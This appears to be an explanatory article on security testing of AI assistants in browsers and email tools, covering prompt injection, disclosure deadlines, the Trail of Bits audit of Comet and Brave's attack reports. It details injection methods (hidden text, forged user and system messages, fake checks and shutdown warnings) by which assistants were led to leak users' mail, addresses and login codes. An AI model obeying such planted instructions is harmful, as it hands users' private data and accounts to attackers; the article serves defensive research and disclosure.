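# Security analyses of AI features in consumer software, and how researchers and vendors handle the flaws they find

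## What is being tested, and how a security flaw is normally reported

Many web browsers, email clients and writing tools now include an assistant built on a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The assistant reads the user's web pages, emails and drafts. It can summarise and write text, and in many products it can also click buttons, fill in forms and send messages. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, some of whom write text meant for the assistant to try to get the user's private data. Security researchers test products for this weakness and for older kinds of flaw. They have examined Perplexity's Comet browser and the writing and email tools sold under the names Grammarly and Superhuman, among other products. They usually report what they find to the vendor, the company that makes the product, before they tell anyone else.

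### What the assistant can see and do

An AI browser, which researchers also call an "agentic browser", is a web browser or browser extension with a built-in assistant that can read pages and often act on them for the user. A user might ask it to compare the prices in three open tabs and put the cheapest item in a basket. The AI browser then sends the model the request, the text of those pages, and sometimes a picture of the screen. The model returns text, and ordinary code turns some of that text into actions, such as opening an address or pressing a button. These actions happen in the user's session, so a shop or bank where the user is logged in treats the assistant's clicks as the user's.

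An assistant in an email client can usually reach fewer places, but the material it handles is more sensitive because it includes years of correspondence, with bank statements, contracts and password-reset messages. A writing tool works on the document or text field the user is working in. If it runs as a browser extension, it can have access to text fields on nearly every site the user visits.

### Why a model follows text that it was only meant to read

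A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model has no separate categories for data and instructions. A vendor can add a line to mark where the email begins, but that line is more text in the same sequence.

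In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions in text it was given as data. The injection is direct when the user supplies the text, for example to make a customer-service chatbot ignore its operator's rules. It is indirect when the text arrives in a page, email or file that the user did not write. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve it. A user who injects text directly is the attacker, and the vendor bears most of the harm. The indirect form matters most in browsers and mailboxes because its victim is often the user.

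The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that many people now use it to mean jailbreaking, which is prompting a model to produce something its maker forbids. Developers who think prompt injection means getting a model to give an embarrassing answer about napalm often dismiss it as someone else's problem.

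The underlying mistake, sending data and commands through the same channel, is older than desktop computers. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried voices and switching commands over the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the exchange. Engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, using a signalling system that was standard from the 1980s. SQL injection exploits the same mistake in databases. A visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the site pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately, as data that is never executed.

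Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because the two have the same cause. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because security staff who accept it will expect a similar fix, but a language model has no separate slot for data. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider with few privileges tricks into acting on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will remain confusable and there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

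Vendors have partial defences. They train models to give priority to the real instructions, mark outside text as such, and scan for suspicious phrases. Each lowers the share of attacks that succeed, but an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways, and Willison remarks that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would earn a failing grade in web security. David C therefore puts more weight on limits in ordinary code, and cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. The rule is sound, but a vendor that applied it strictly to an email assistant would have to give up part of what it sells, because summarising an inbox means reading strangers' messages and private ones together.

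### Three conditions for stealing data

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Willison argues that an assistant is vulnerable to exfiltration when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and has some way to send data out.

In a hypothetical attack, Anna asks the assistant in her email client to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a sender she doesn't know, looks like an advertisement. Below the advertisement, in white text on a white background, the sender has written instructions for the assistant to find the balance on the latest bank statement in the mailbox and end the summary with a small image whose web address contains that figure. The assistant can search the mailbox, so it finds the statement and includes the image in the summary. To display the image, Anna's email client requests it from the server named in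 the address. That server belongs to the attacker, and its log now contains Anna's balance. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because it needs no action from the victim beyond normal use of the product.

If the assistant had been able to open only the one message, it would not have had access to the balance. If it had read only messages that Anna wrote herself, it would not have read the hidden paragraph. And if the email client had loaded images only from the vendor's own servers, the request to the attacker's server would have failed, and the attacker would not have received the balance.

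Vendors mostly work on the last condition, a way to send data out. Willison lists fourteen products in which he had seen this kind of exploit between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. Such a repair is quick and easy to check, but the model is still just as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text, so the next route someone finds will work too. The three conditions also describe only theft, and an assistant that can't send data anywhere could still delete Anna's mail.

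### The browser's older rules, and older attacks

Browsers have kept strangers' content away from private data for decades, chiefly through the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another site's content. An origin is roughly a site's address, made up of the protocol, host name and port number. A script on a recipe page can't read the webmail open in the next tab because the two pages have different origins.

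This rule only restricts scripts on web pages, so it doesn't apply to an AI assistant, which is part of the browser and can read whatever the user can. A sentence on the recipe page may therefore get the assistant to open the webmail. Outside researchers found this gap in Comet and other browsers.

A content security policy is a list, set by a web application, of the addresses from which it may load images, scripts and other content. A strict list would have protected Anna, but a list can fail if it includes an address that an attacker can use to collect data. Willison (2026) explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that the Superhuman email client allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, and a form on that address will store data sent to it in what looks like an image request.

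Researchers often compare the new attacks with two old ones. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page on a legitimate site, for instance by posting it in a comment that the site doesn't filter. Visitors' browsers run the script with all the rights of that site because it has the site's origin. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker's page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a request to change the email address on the visitor's account. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie, so the other site carries out the request as if the visitor had made it.

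Indirect prompt injection resembles both cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, because the assistant follows instructions in a stranger's comment and acts with the user's logins. The usual defenses against those attacks work poorly here. Sites prevent cross-site scripting by converting outsiders' code into harmless characters, but an attack on an assistant may contain only ordinary sentences. They prevent request forgery by putting a secret token in each genuine form, but a misled assistant opens the genuine form and submits it with the token.

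### From finding to publication

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it once there is a fix or an agreed or announced date has passed. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between researchers and vendors. Its publication *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the usual phases and roles, and treats disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with what they know about the flaw and who else needs to know.

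A researcher who finds a flaw, such as an email client that loads images from any address, builds a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw. Researchers run it on their own accounts to avoid exposing other people's data and to lower the legal risk, which some vendors reduce further by promising not to sue. A proof of concept may show only one step, such as the image request. An end-to-end attack runs every step, from the planted email to the figure in the server log, and is much harder for the vendor to dispute.

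The researcher then reports the flaw privately, by email, through a web form or through a bug bounty, a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. If the vendor doesn't answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take up the case. Once the vendor acknowledges the report, its staff begin triage. They try to reproduce the flaw, check that it is in scope (that the vendor accepts reports on that product or type of flaw), look for earlier reports of it, and decide how urgent it is. Language models make flaws harder to reproduce because, as Willison points out, the models don't behave the same way every time. An attack that worked for the researcher in four attempts out of ten may well fail when a vendor's employee tries it once.

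After the vendor fixes a flaw, the researcher repeats the attack to check that the fix works. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recalls several occasions on which a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. With an AI assistant, this retest is often the only check an outsider can make, because much of the product runs on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't inspect the change. But a repair on the server reaches every user at once, while a patch for an installed program protects only those who install it.

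Usually the vendor publishes an advisory, the researcher publishes an article, or both do. Many advisories carry a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, some vendors are authorized to assign these identifiers to flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC assigns one in the cases it coordinates if no affected vendor can or will. The identifier often comes with a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much damage follows. Scores of 9 and above are critical. The researcher normally receives public credit and, under a bug bounty, money.

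Two voluntary international standards cover how vendors handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147:2018, *Vulnerability disclosure*, covers how to receive and acknowledge reports, what an advisory should contain, and what to put in a published disclosure policy. ISO/IEC 30111:2019, *Vulnerability handling processes*, covers the vendor's internal work, from verifying a report to developing and releasing the remedy. A vendor that follows 30111 also needs an internal policy that names who is responsible at each stage, sets a target schedule for fixes, and provides safeguards against leaks before a fix is ready.

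### Silence, full publication and the word "responsible"

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two simpler courses. One is to tell the vendor and then keep quiet for as long as the vendor likes, even forever. The case for silence is that publishing details before a fix helps attackers while users have no defence. Its weakness is that someone else may already know about the flaw. According to Project Zero, Google's researchers worked to vendors' timetables for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some flaws were never fixed. CERT/CC adds that researchers who see no qualified route to publication often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act.

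The other option is full disclosure, in which the researcher releases every detail to everyone at once. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) gives three arguments for it: attackers may already be using the flaw, users who know about it can protect themselves immediately, and a vendor under public pressure works faster. The second argument has some force for AI features, since a user who hears that an assistant leaks mail can often switch it off. But unlike attackers, few home users follow security news.

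Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers very little, because its reports usually expose one part of a longer chain, and anyone able to build the rest could have managed without the report. This is persuasive for memory errors deep inside a browser, but much less so for prompt injection, where the whole attack may be a paragraph of English that anyone can copy. Project Zero itself lists design flaws and logic errors, which take little further work to exploit, among the disclosed bugs that attackers wait for.

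Many people still call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". Google objected in 2010 that the name implied that researchers who did otherwise were irresponsible, and that vendors used it to delay repairs, sometimes for years. Leaving a known flaw open that long could itself be irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the old name the same month, and Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) quoted the security specialist Chris Wysopal, who had called "responsible" too loaded a word. The old name still appears, for example in the title of an article by Melissa Hathaway that Schneier (2026) passes on in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

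### The 90-day deadline

A researcher who reports a flaw commonly gives the vendor 90 days to fix it before publishing. No law sets this deadline, and other deadlines came before it. CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's 2010 article proposed a maximum of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Project Zero then adopted 90 days, and Google (2015) extended that to all its researchers, calling it a middle-of-the-road choice. At the time, Yahoo also allowed 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws, allowed 120.

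Vendors disliked the fixed disclosure deadline. Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* quotes Microsoft's head of security response, who said that publishing flaws with exploit details endangered millions of customers. Microsoft also objected that flaws differ too much for one arbitrary deadline. Google compromised by adding a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patches were nearly ready.

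The deadline seems to have worked. By July 2025 Project Zero had applied it to 2,131 flaws that were by then fixed or public, and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. But these are the team's own figures, and it concedes that some vendors handled its reports before others that had no deadline. Some of the speed may therefore have come from delaying reports by less famous researchers.

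In 2026 the custom began to weaken. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the case against it made by security analyst Himanshu Anand. In April he told an online shop about a flaw that let customers pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. With a language model's help, he also turned a published patch for React, a widely used web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. A 90-day wait assumes that the finder is probably alone and that attackers need days or weeks to work backwards from a patch, and both assumptions now look unsafe.

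Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, and without the old grace period. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The cuts are gradual because vendors warned that a sudden one would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) went further. For flaws the company reports from January 2027, it will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise.

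Silvanovich leaves severity out of the disclosure timetable, arguing that attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one and that severity changes only the harm that follows. Anthropic sets a shorter limit for severe flaws, which makes sense if the aim is to limit that harm. Both policies allow exceptions, and each binds only the organisation that issued it. An independent researcher who finds a flaw in an email assistant still chooses the disclosure date, usually in negotiation with the vendor.

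## Audits that the vendor commissions

A vendor can also pay a security firm to attack a product before its release. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy in New York, to do this for Comet. The firm tested Comet's assistant in April 2025, about three months before the launch, and found several ways to make it send a user's email to a stranger. Trail of Bits described the work in a February 2026 article, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

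In a commissioned audit, the firm reports its findings to the vendor, and the vendor decides whether to share them with anyone else. No 90-day disclosure deadline applies.

### What the client buys

A Trail of Bits audit starts with a kickoff meeting. The firm sets up a shared chat where its consultants and the client's engineers can question each other, holds weekly status meetings, and finishes with a written report and a meeting to discuss it. According to the firm's *Every part of the report does a job*, each finding gets one score for severity (how bad the result could be) and another for difficulty (how hard the flaw is to reach). The cover gives the weeks of staff time spent, which the firm calls the most important number for weighing a finding. It matters because three serious flaws found in a week suggest a worse product than three found in three months. After the client makes fixes,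 the consultants test again and add the results to the report.

A review of Private Processing, commissioned by Meta, shows the full procedure. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. Meta built Private Processing to offer AI summaries while keeping that protection. The system processes messages in sealed-off hardware on Meta's servers. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the system in February 2025, with access to source code, documentation and running machines. They made 28 findings and rated eight as high severity. In April and May, they spent five engineer-days testing Meta's repairs and counted 16 findings as resolved, four as partly resolved and eight as unresolved. Their exclusions included physical tampering and other companies' firmware.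 They warn that a time-limited review, which often relies on the client's own information, can't produce a complete list of flaws.

### Mapping Comet

The Comet work began with a threat model, a description of a system's parts and the ways an attacker could get from one to another. Trail of Bits (2025) calls its method TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). The method extends a Mozilla procedure for assessing single components so that it covers whole systems. The consultants and the client list the components and draw a trust boundary wherever a security control separates two of them, or should. Components that share the same boundaries form a trust zone. The consultants then work out which kinds of attacker could use each connection that crosses a boundary, and what they could do with it.

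Trail of Bits divided Comet into two main trust zones. The user's machine holds the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers run the chat and the assistant's session. To get anything from the user's machine, the model has to call a tool, a function that the browser runs for it. The tools that Trail of Bits mentions fetch the content of a web address, control the browser, and search the browsing history. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, an outside analysis of the browser's code, identifies the function that passes each call to the right handler.

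Each tool is a path for data between the two zones, and Comet's tools met all three of Willison's conditions for stealing data. Fetching a page could bring in a stranger's text or, on a site where the user was logged in, private data. Opening an address could send data out. Together these paths make a complete route from a user's Gmail to an attacker, and the assistant routinely takes each step for legitimate reasons. The testers only had to find wording that would make the model take the steps in that order. Someone who only typed hostile sentences into the chat might have found the same route, but wouldn't have known which other routes were still untested.

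### Getting the assistant to follow the page

In every attack, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail content ended up on the attacker's server. The firm used four techniques, often combining two of them:

- The page gives directions for summarising it, which look like part of the job because the user has just asked for a summary.
- The page presents a fake security check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors), and tells the assistant how to pass it.
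- Some of the text imitates the format of the vendor's standing instructions.
- Some of the text imitates a message from the user.

The simplest attack used only false instructions for summarizing a web page. According to these instructions, the page's text was split into three pieces at other URLs on the same site, and the assistant had to fetch and join them. One of those URLs redirected to Gmail. The browser followed the redirect with the user's cookies, so the assistant received the user's mail as one of the pieces. The assistant then added the content of all three to the URL for joining them and opened it, and the attacker's server saved the mail. The instructions did not need to mention Gmail, so a filter that searched the page for references to email would have found nothing.

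Other attacks relied more on social pressure. One posed as an abuse check, with a promise to discard the data straight afterwards and a threat of a 24-hour lockout if the assistant refused. Another used a fake validator that took the user's mail and reported with 98% confidence that the content was safe. A third attack used two pages. The first contained a forged user message that gave the assistant permission to share personal information with the attacker's site, and the second contained instructions that used that permission.

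### The attack that needed its spelling mistakes

One version of the three-pieces attack added a fake system warning that the assistant might be shut down for poor performance. The testers had accidentally misspelled three words in the warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concludes that the attack needs the mistakes to work, but does not explain why. One guess is that the model had learned in training to distrust similar warnings in correct English.

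The firm doesn't give the number of attempts, which matters because a model's responses can vary from one run to the next. If the attack worked half the time regardless of spelling, one attempt with the mistakes and one without would produce this result one time in four. If the effect is real, a vendor employee who corrected the spelling before testing the text would conclude that the researcher was wrong. A vendor that saw the original text fail after a repair would also learn very little about whether the same request would work in slightly different words.

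Testers can measure how often an attack succeeds over many runs and many wordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues did this with imitation websites in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). In one test, the assistant first handled a user's data on an airline page and then read a Reddit page with planted instructions to post that data. In BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, handwritten instructions worked in 11% of 100 runs, and in 43% after another model had repeatedly rewritten them. So a useful report of a prompt injection gives the exact text, the model version, and the number of attempts and successes.

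### Four zones and four violations

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, presents a more general model based on tests of several AI browsers. The firm doesn't name the browsers, partly because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The model has four trust zones. The chat context is the conversation and the assistant's working state. Third-party servers are mainly those of the company that runs the language model. Each website the user deals with is a separate zone, which the firm calls a browsing origin. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages.

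The map of Comet put all the user's browsing data in a single zone. Separating the websites is an improvement, because the attacks on Comet carried data from one website to another.

A violation occurs when data crosses between zones without adequate control. Trail of Bits defines four classes:

| Class | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The assistant reads a PDF that contains instructions |
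| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat, and on to the model's provider | The assistant reads the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat into a browsing origin | The assistant logs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat to the external network | The assistant opens an address that contains private data |

INJECTION alone does some harm. The testers used it to make an assistant claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Adding CTX_OUT lets an attacker read the chat, and adding CTX_IN as well lets the attacker read the user's data on other sites. With INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, an attacker can make the assistant open a login link on a malicious page and silently sign the user in to the attacker's account. The user may then type private information into that account, thinking it is their own.

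One of the firm's attacks uses three of the classes. A user who is logged in to a service that displays their name asks the assistant to summarise a text on GitHub, where anyone can post. The text contains an instruction that redefines "summarise" as carrying out the steps below, and the INJECTION is complete once this is in the chat. Following these steps, the assistant opens the service. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the page that loads includes the user's name, which then enters the chat (CTX_IN). For CTX_OUT, the assistant puts the name in front of "wikipedia.org" and tries to open the resulting address. The address doesn't exist, but the browser has to look it up in DNS, the internet's directory of names, to find that out, and anyone watching the lookup can read the user's name in it.

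This works only if the lookups are unencrypted and the attacker can see them, so the threat is narrower than in the Comet attacks. The testers chose this method because wikipedia.org is likely to be on any list of approved websites, so such a list doesn't stop it. They also got data out through Google searches. Trail of Bits therefore counts any tool that can make a request as a possible CTX_OUT.

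### Limiting requests by origin

The firm's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to assistants. The browser would keep a list of origins for each chat and add the origin of every page that a tool loads. It would also add each attached file as a separate origin. While the list was empty, the assistant would be allowed to make any request. Once the list held one origin, the assistant could send requests only to that origin. If the list held more than one, the assistant could send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

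If a user starts a new chat and asks for train times from a particular website, the request goes through because the list is empty and the chat contains no text from strangers. The website's origin then becomes the first entry on the list. This is harmless, and the rule doesn't inconvenience the user.

When the list holds one origin, the rule blocks simple attempts to steal mail. If a recipe page tells the assistant to open the user's webmail, the browser refuses because the webmail has a different origin. The Comet attacks are harder to judge. The page told the assistant to open another address on the attacker's own site, which the rule allows, and that address redirected to Gmail. If the browser lists the origin of the page that finally loaded, the list now holds two origins and the mail can't leave the chat. If it lists only the origin of the address the assistant asked for, the attacker's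 site is still the only entry, and the assistant may send the mail there.

The rule does not prevent theft within one site. For example, a stranger's email in Anna's webmail could tell the assistant to forward her bank statement to the sender. The email, the statement and the "send" button all have the same origin. Trail of Bits found this problem on Instagram, where a direct message could make the assistant collect contact names or parts of other messages, and Instagram's own chat could be used to send them to the attacker.

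The rule restricts what the assistant can do when a task involves two origins. If a user with shops open in two tabs asks it to put the cheaper kettle in the basket, the assistant can read both pages and say which kettle is cheaper, but it can't then add that kettle to the basket. If the shops aren't open yet, it can't visit the second after the first. Web search is restricted even more. The firm would count a search as bringing in several origins and allow it only in a chat that has none, so the assistant apparently couldn't open any of the results.

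Wang and colleagues object that labeling everything the assistant writes with every earlier origin causes many false alarms. Their alternative, SOPGuard, asks the model which earlier pages a piece of text came from. If the text is about to go into a page with a different origin, the browser asks the user first. In BrowserOS, this cut violations on the team's own benchmark to zero and made tasks 2% to 6% slower. But the benchmark counts only data written into a page, so it would not count the three-pieces attack on Comet, which sent the mail out in a web address. SOPGuard also depends on the model to identify its sources, whereas ordinary code can enforce the Trail of Bits rule by counting. The two stronger models identified their sources with high accuracy, but users must still read the warning before they click "Approve".

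Google chose something in between for Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to AI browsers. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* describes one of the defences, Agent Origin Sets, which give each task one list of sites the assistant may only read and another of sites where it may also act. Other browser makers have been less careful. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers, found that a successful prompt injection can get around the same-origin policy in the least restrictive ones.

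Trail of Bits also suggests a much simpler repair, running the assistant's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This should have stopped all the attacks on Comet, because the redirect to Gmail would have led to a login page. It would also have required users to log in again before the assistant could do anything in their accounts, removing a convenience that is much of what Perplexity was selling.

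### What the client controls

The best argument for a commissioned audit is that testers can find a flaw before it endangers anyone, while the developers can still change the design. The testers can also ask the developers how the product works, whereas Zenity Labs had to reverse-engineer Comet.

The client pays for a certain amount of work on certain parts of the product, so readers need to know how much and which parts. Trail of Bits' article on Comet gives neither the staff time nor any severity scores, although the firm puts the staff time on the cover of every report it publishes. The article also doesn't list what the testers left out or include a retest of Perplexity's repairs. The firm's *full content index* lists the WhatsApp review, but no report on Comet among its entries from April 2025 to May 2026.

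A security firm's article about an audit is a poor substitute for the report, even when the firm publishes both. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens by saying that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. But the table in the report by Hess and colleagues lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. There is no such table for Comet. Meta also commissioned a second review of the same WhatsApp feature from another security firm, NCC Group (2025), which spent 115 person-days on it.

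Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the Comet article that the audit helped the company find the gaps and "close" them before launch. Comet came out in July 2025. The browser maker Brave published a report of security flaws in it on 20 August, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, relays Brave's explanation that a request to summarise a page could lead Comet to follow instructions on that page, which could give an attacker access to the user's emails. Trail of Bits had used the same request to reach the same kind of data four months earlier.

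Polley's statement may still be true in a narrow sense. Perplexity may have blocked the attacks that the auditors showed it but left the assistant open to similar ones. A change to the browser between April and July may also have undone a fix. Trail of Bits (2025) warns in *Continuous TRAIL* that a threat model covers only the risks present at the time of the assessment. A dated retest would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither company has published one. The Decoder reported that Perplexity later developed BrowseSafe, a detector for injected text, so the company evidently didn't consider the problem solved. Brave told Comet's users about the danger in August 2025, but the auditors didn't do so until February 2026.

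## Outside researchers' reports on AI browsers

Brave makes an open-source web browser with nearly 100 million users. In the summer of 2025, while Brave was preparing to let its own assistant, Leo, browse on the user's behalf, its staff examined how other products had built the same feature. They found that in Perplexity's browser, Comet, a stranger's comment on Reddit could lead to the theft of a user's Perplexity account. Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib described the attack that August in the first article of Brave's series *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing*.

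An article of this kind is a case report in which someone outside the company demonstrates one attack on one version of a product, explains how it worked, and gives the dates of their dealings with the vendor. Unlike the auditors Perplexity hired before the launch, Brave worked without the developers' help and could choose when to publish.

### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

The attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions for the assistant behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from people until they click on it. Comet still reads the hidden instructions as part of the page. Reddit's defences against cross-site scripting don't help, because the comment contains no code.

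The victim opens the post, clicks "Summarize the current webpage", and does nothing more. Comet sends the victim's request and part of the page to its model without distinguishing between them.

Following the instructions in the comment, the assistant opens the account page on Perplexity's website and reads the victim's email address. The same-origin policy would stop a script on the Reddit page from doing this. Perplexity doesn't have to relax that policy for Reddit through cross-origin resource sharing for the attack to work, because the assistant opens the page as the victim would, with the victim's cookies.

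The attacker now needs a way to log in. Perplexity lets users log in with a one-time password, a short code it sends by email, but a user who is already logged in has no reason to request one. The instructions therefore send the assistant to Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end of the domain name. This address leads to the same service, but the browser treats it as a different site and doesn't send the existing login cookie. The assistant gets a login page and enters the email address, and Perplexity sends the code.

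The assistant then opens Gmail, where the victim is also logged in, and reads the one-time password. Such a password protects an account only if no one else can read the owner's email, but Comet's assistant could read it and was following an attacker's instructions.

Finally, the assistant replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code. The attacker reads the reply and logs in, though anyone else who saw the thread in time could do the same. A filter that blocked unfamiliar websites would not have stopped this, because the data went to Reddit, the site the victim was reading.

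The attack works only if the victim is logged in to both Gmail and Reddit and the attacker uses the code before it expires. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet, because many people stay logged in to both sites and a simple program could watch the thread. The origin rule that Trail of Bits later proposed would have stopped the attack at the first step, because with Reddit on the chat's list, the assistant could have sent requests only to Reddit.

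Brave warns that such an attack could also reach bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. The demonstration took over only one Perplexity account, so it doesn't prove this wider claim. But the Gmail step makes the claim plausible, because many services let someone log in or reset a password with a code sent by email.

### Twenty-six days

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix on 27 July. Brave repeated its tests the next day, found the fix incomplete, and sent more details. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. A final test on 13 August suggested the fix now worked, and Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after its report.

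Brave later added a note to the article saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again. Brave had therefore published the details of an attack it believed was fixed while a version of it still worked. This mistake is easy to make when a retest covers only a few wordings of the attack.

Perplexity's head of communications told the press, "This vulnerability is fixed." According to PPC Land, the company also mentioned its bug bounty and said it had worked directly with Brave on the repair. This conflicts with Brave's note, unless Perplexity meant only the demonstrated attack and Brave meant every attack like it. PPC Land adds that Perplexity did not publicly say which flaws it had fixed and which design weaknesses remained.

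### Pictures, and pages the user only visits

Brave published two more attacks on 21 October 2025. The first again targeted Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint light blue on yellow, which a person would miss. Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question. The researchers suspect that Comet used text-recognition software, but can't be sure because its code isn't public.

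In the example in Willison's commentary on *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the user only asked who the author of a picture was. The assistant then opened the Perplexity account page, found the user's email address, and opened a URL on the attacker's site with the email address added to the end. A filter that scanned the page's text would have missed the instructions because they were part of a picture. Whatever changes Perplexity made in August evidently didn't cover this second way into the model.

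The other AI browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted. It also sent a page's content to the model as soon as the user asked it to go there, so the user didn't have to request a summary. In the demonstration, Fellou opened a page, followed the instructions on it to Gmail, read the subject line of the latest email, and sent it to the attacker's site in a web address. A person reading the page would probably have been suspicious, but the assistant began to act before anyone could read it.

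Brave reported the screenshot flaw on 1 October, 20 days before publication, and the Fellou flaw on 20 August, 62 days before. Brave's timelines record no fix for either, and Willison says it isn't clear whether either company made one.

### An attack that worked one time in ten

Brave delayed publishing a fourth attack, on Opera Neon, because Opera asked for time. Neon was then in Early Access, a public test before general release. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe putting instructions in a fully transparent element of a web page. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant opened the user's Opera account page, read the email address there, and sent it to the attacker's server.

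Brave reported the attack on 14 October through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for vendors, and said it planned to publish on 21 October. Three days later the report was closed as "Not Applicable". Opera says the system mistook it for a placeholder because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack. Opera's staff found the report on the morning of 20 October during a routine check of rejected reports. They asked Brave to delay publication and had a fix in production less than eleven hours after finding the report. Brave confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Opera published its account on 23 October, and Brave published its own on 31 October.

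Opera rated the flaw as low risk because its staff could reproduce the attack in only 10% of attempts, and because an attacker would have to lure the user to a particular page and then hope the user made the right request. The need to lure the user does limit this attack somewhat, since an attacker usually can't put transparent elements into someone else's website. It would limit the Comet attack much less, because that attack needed only a comment on Reddit. The request the attacker needed was for a summary, which is one of the main things people use these assistants for.

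Even at a 10% success rate, the attack would expose the email addresses of about 50 out of every 500 people who ask for a summary of the page. An attacker can also improve the wording, as Wang and colleagues did with their own attack.

A low success rate also makes a repair hard to check. If an attack works one time in ten and the vendor changes nothing, ten attempts in a row will still fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A tester needs 29 failures in a row before the chance of getting that result from an unrepaired flaw drops below 5%. Brave's articles don't give the number of attempts for the original attacks or for the retests. Brave's wording for both Comet and Neon, "appears to be patched", is therefore about as strong a claim as it could safely make.

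### Beyond the browser

In June 2026 Brave reported on two products that aren't browsers. One, Mozilla's Tabstack, is a cloud service that other companies' AI agents use to browse the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a test in which Brave asked Tabstack to summarise a page that contained hidden text. Tabstack went to a form on another website, filled it in with the conversation history, and submitted it. The reasoning log showed no sign that the model had detected a conflict with its task.

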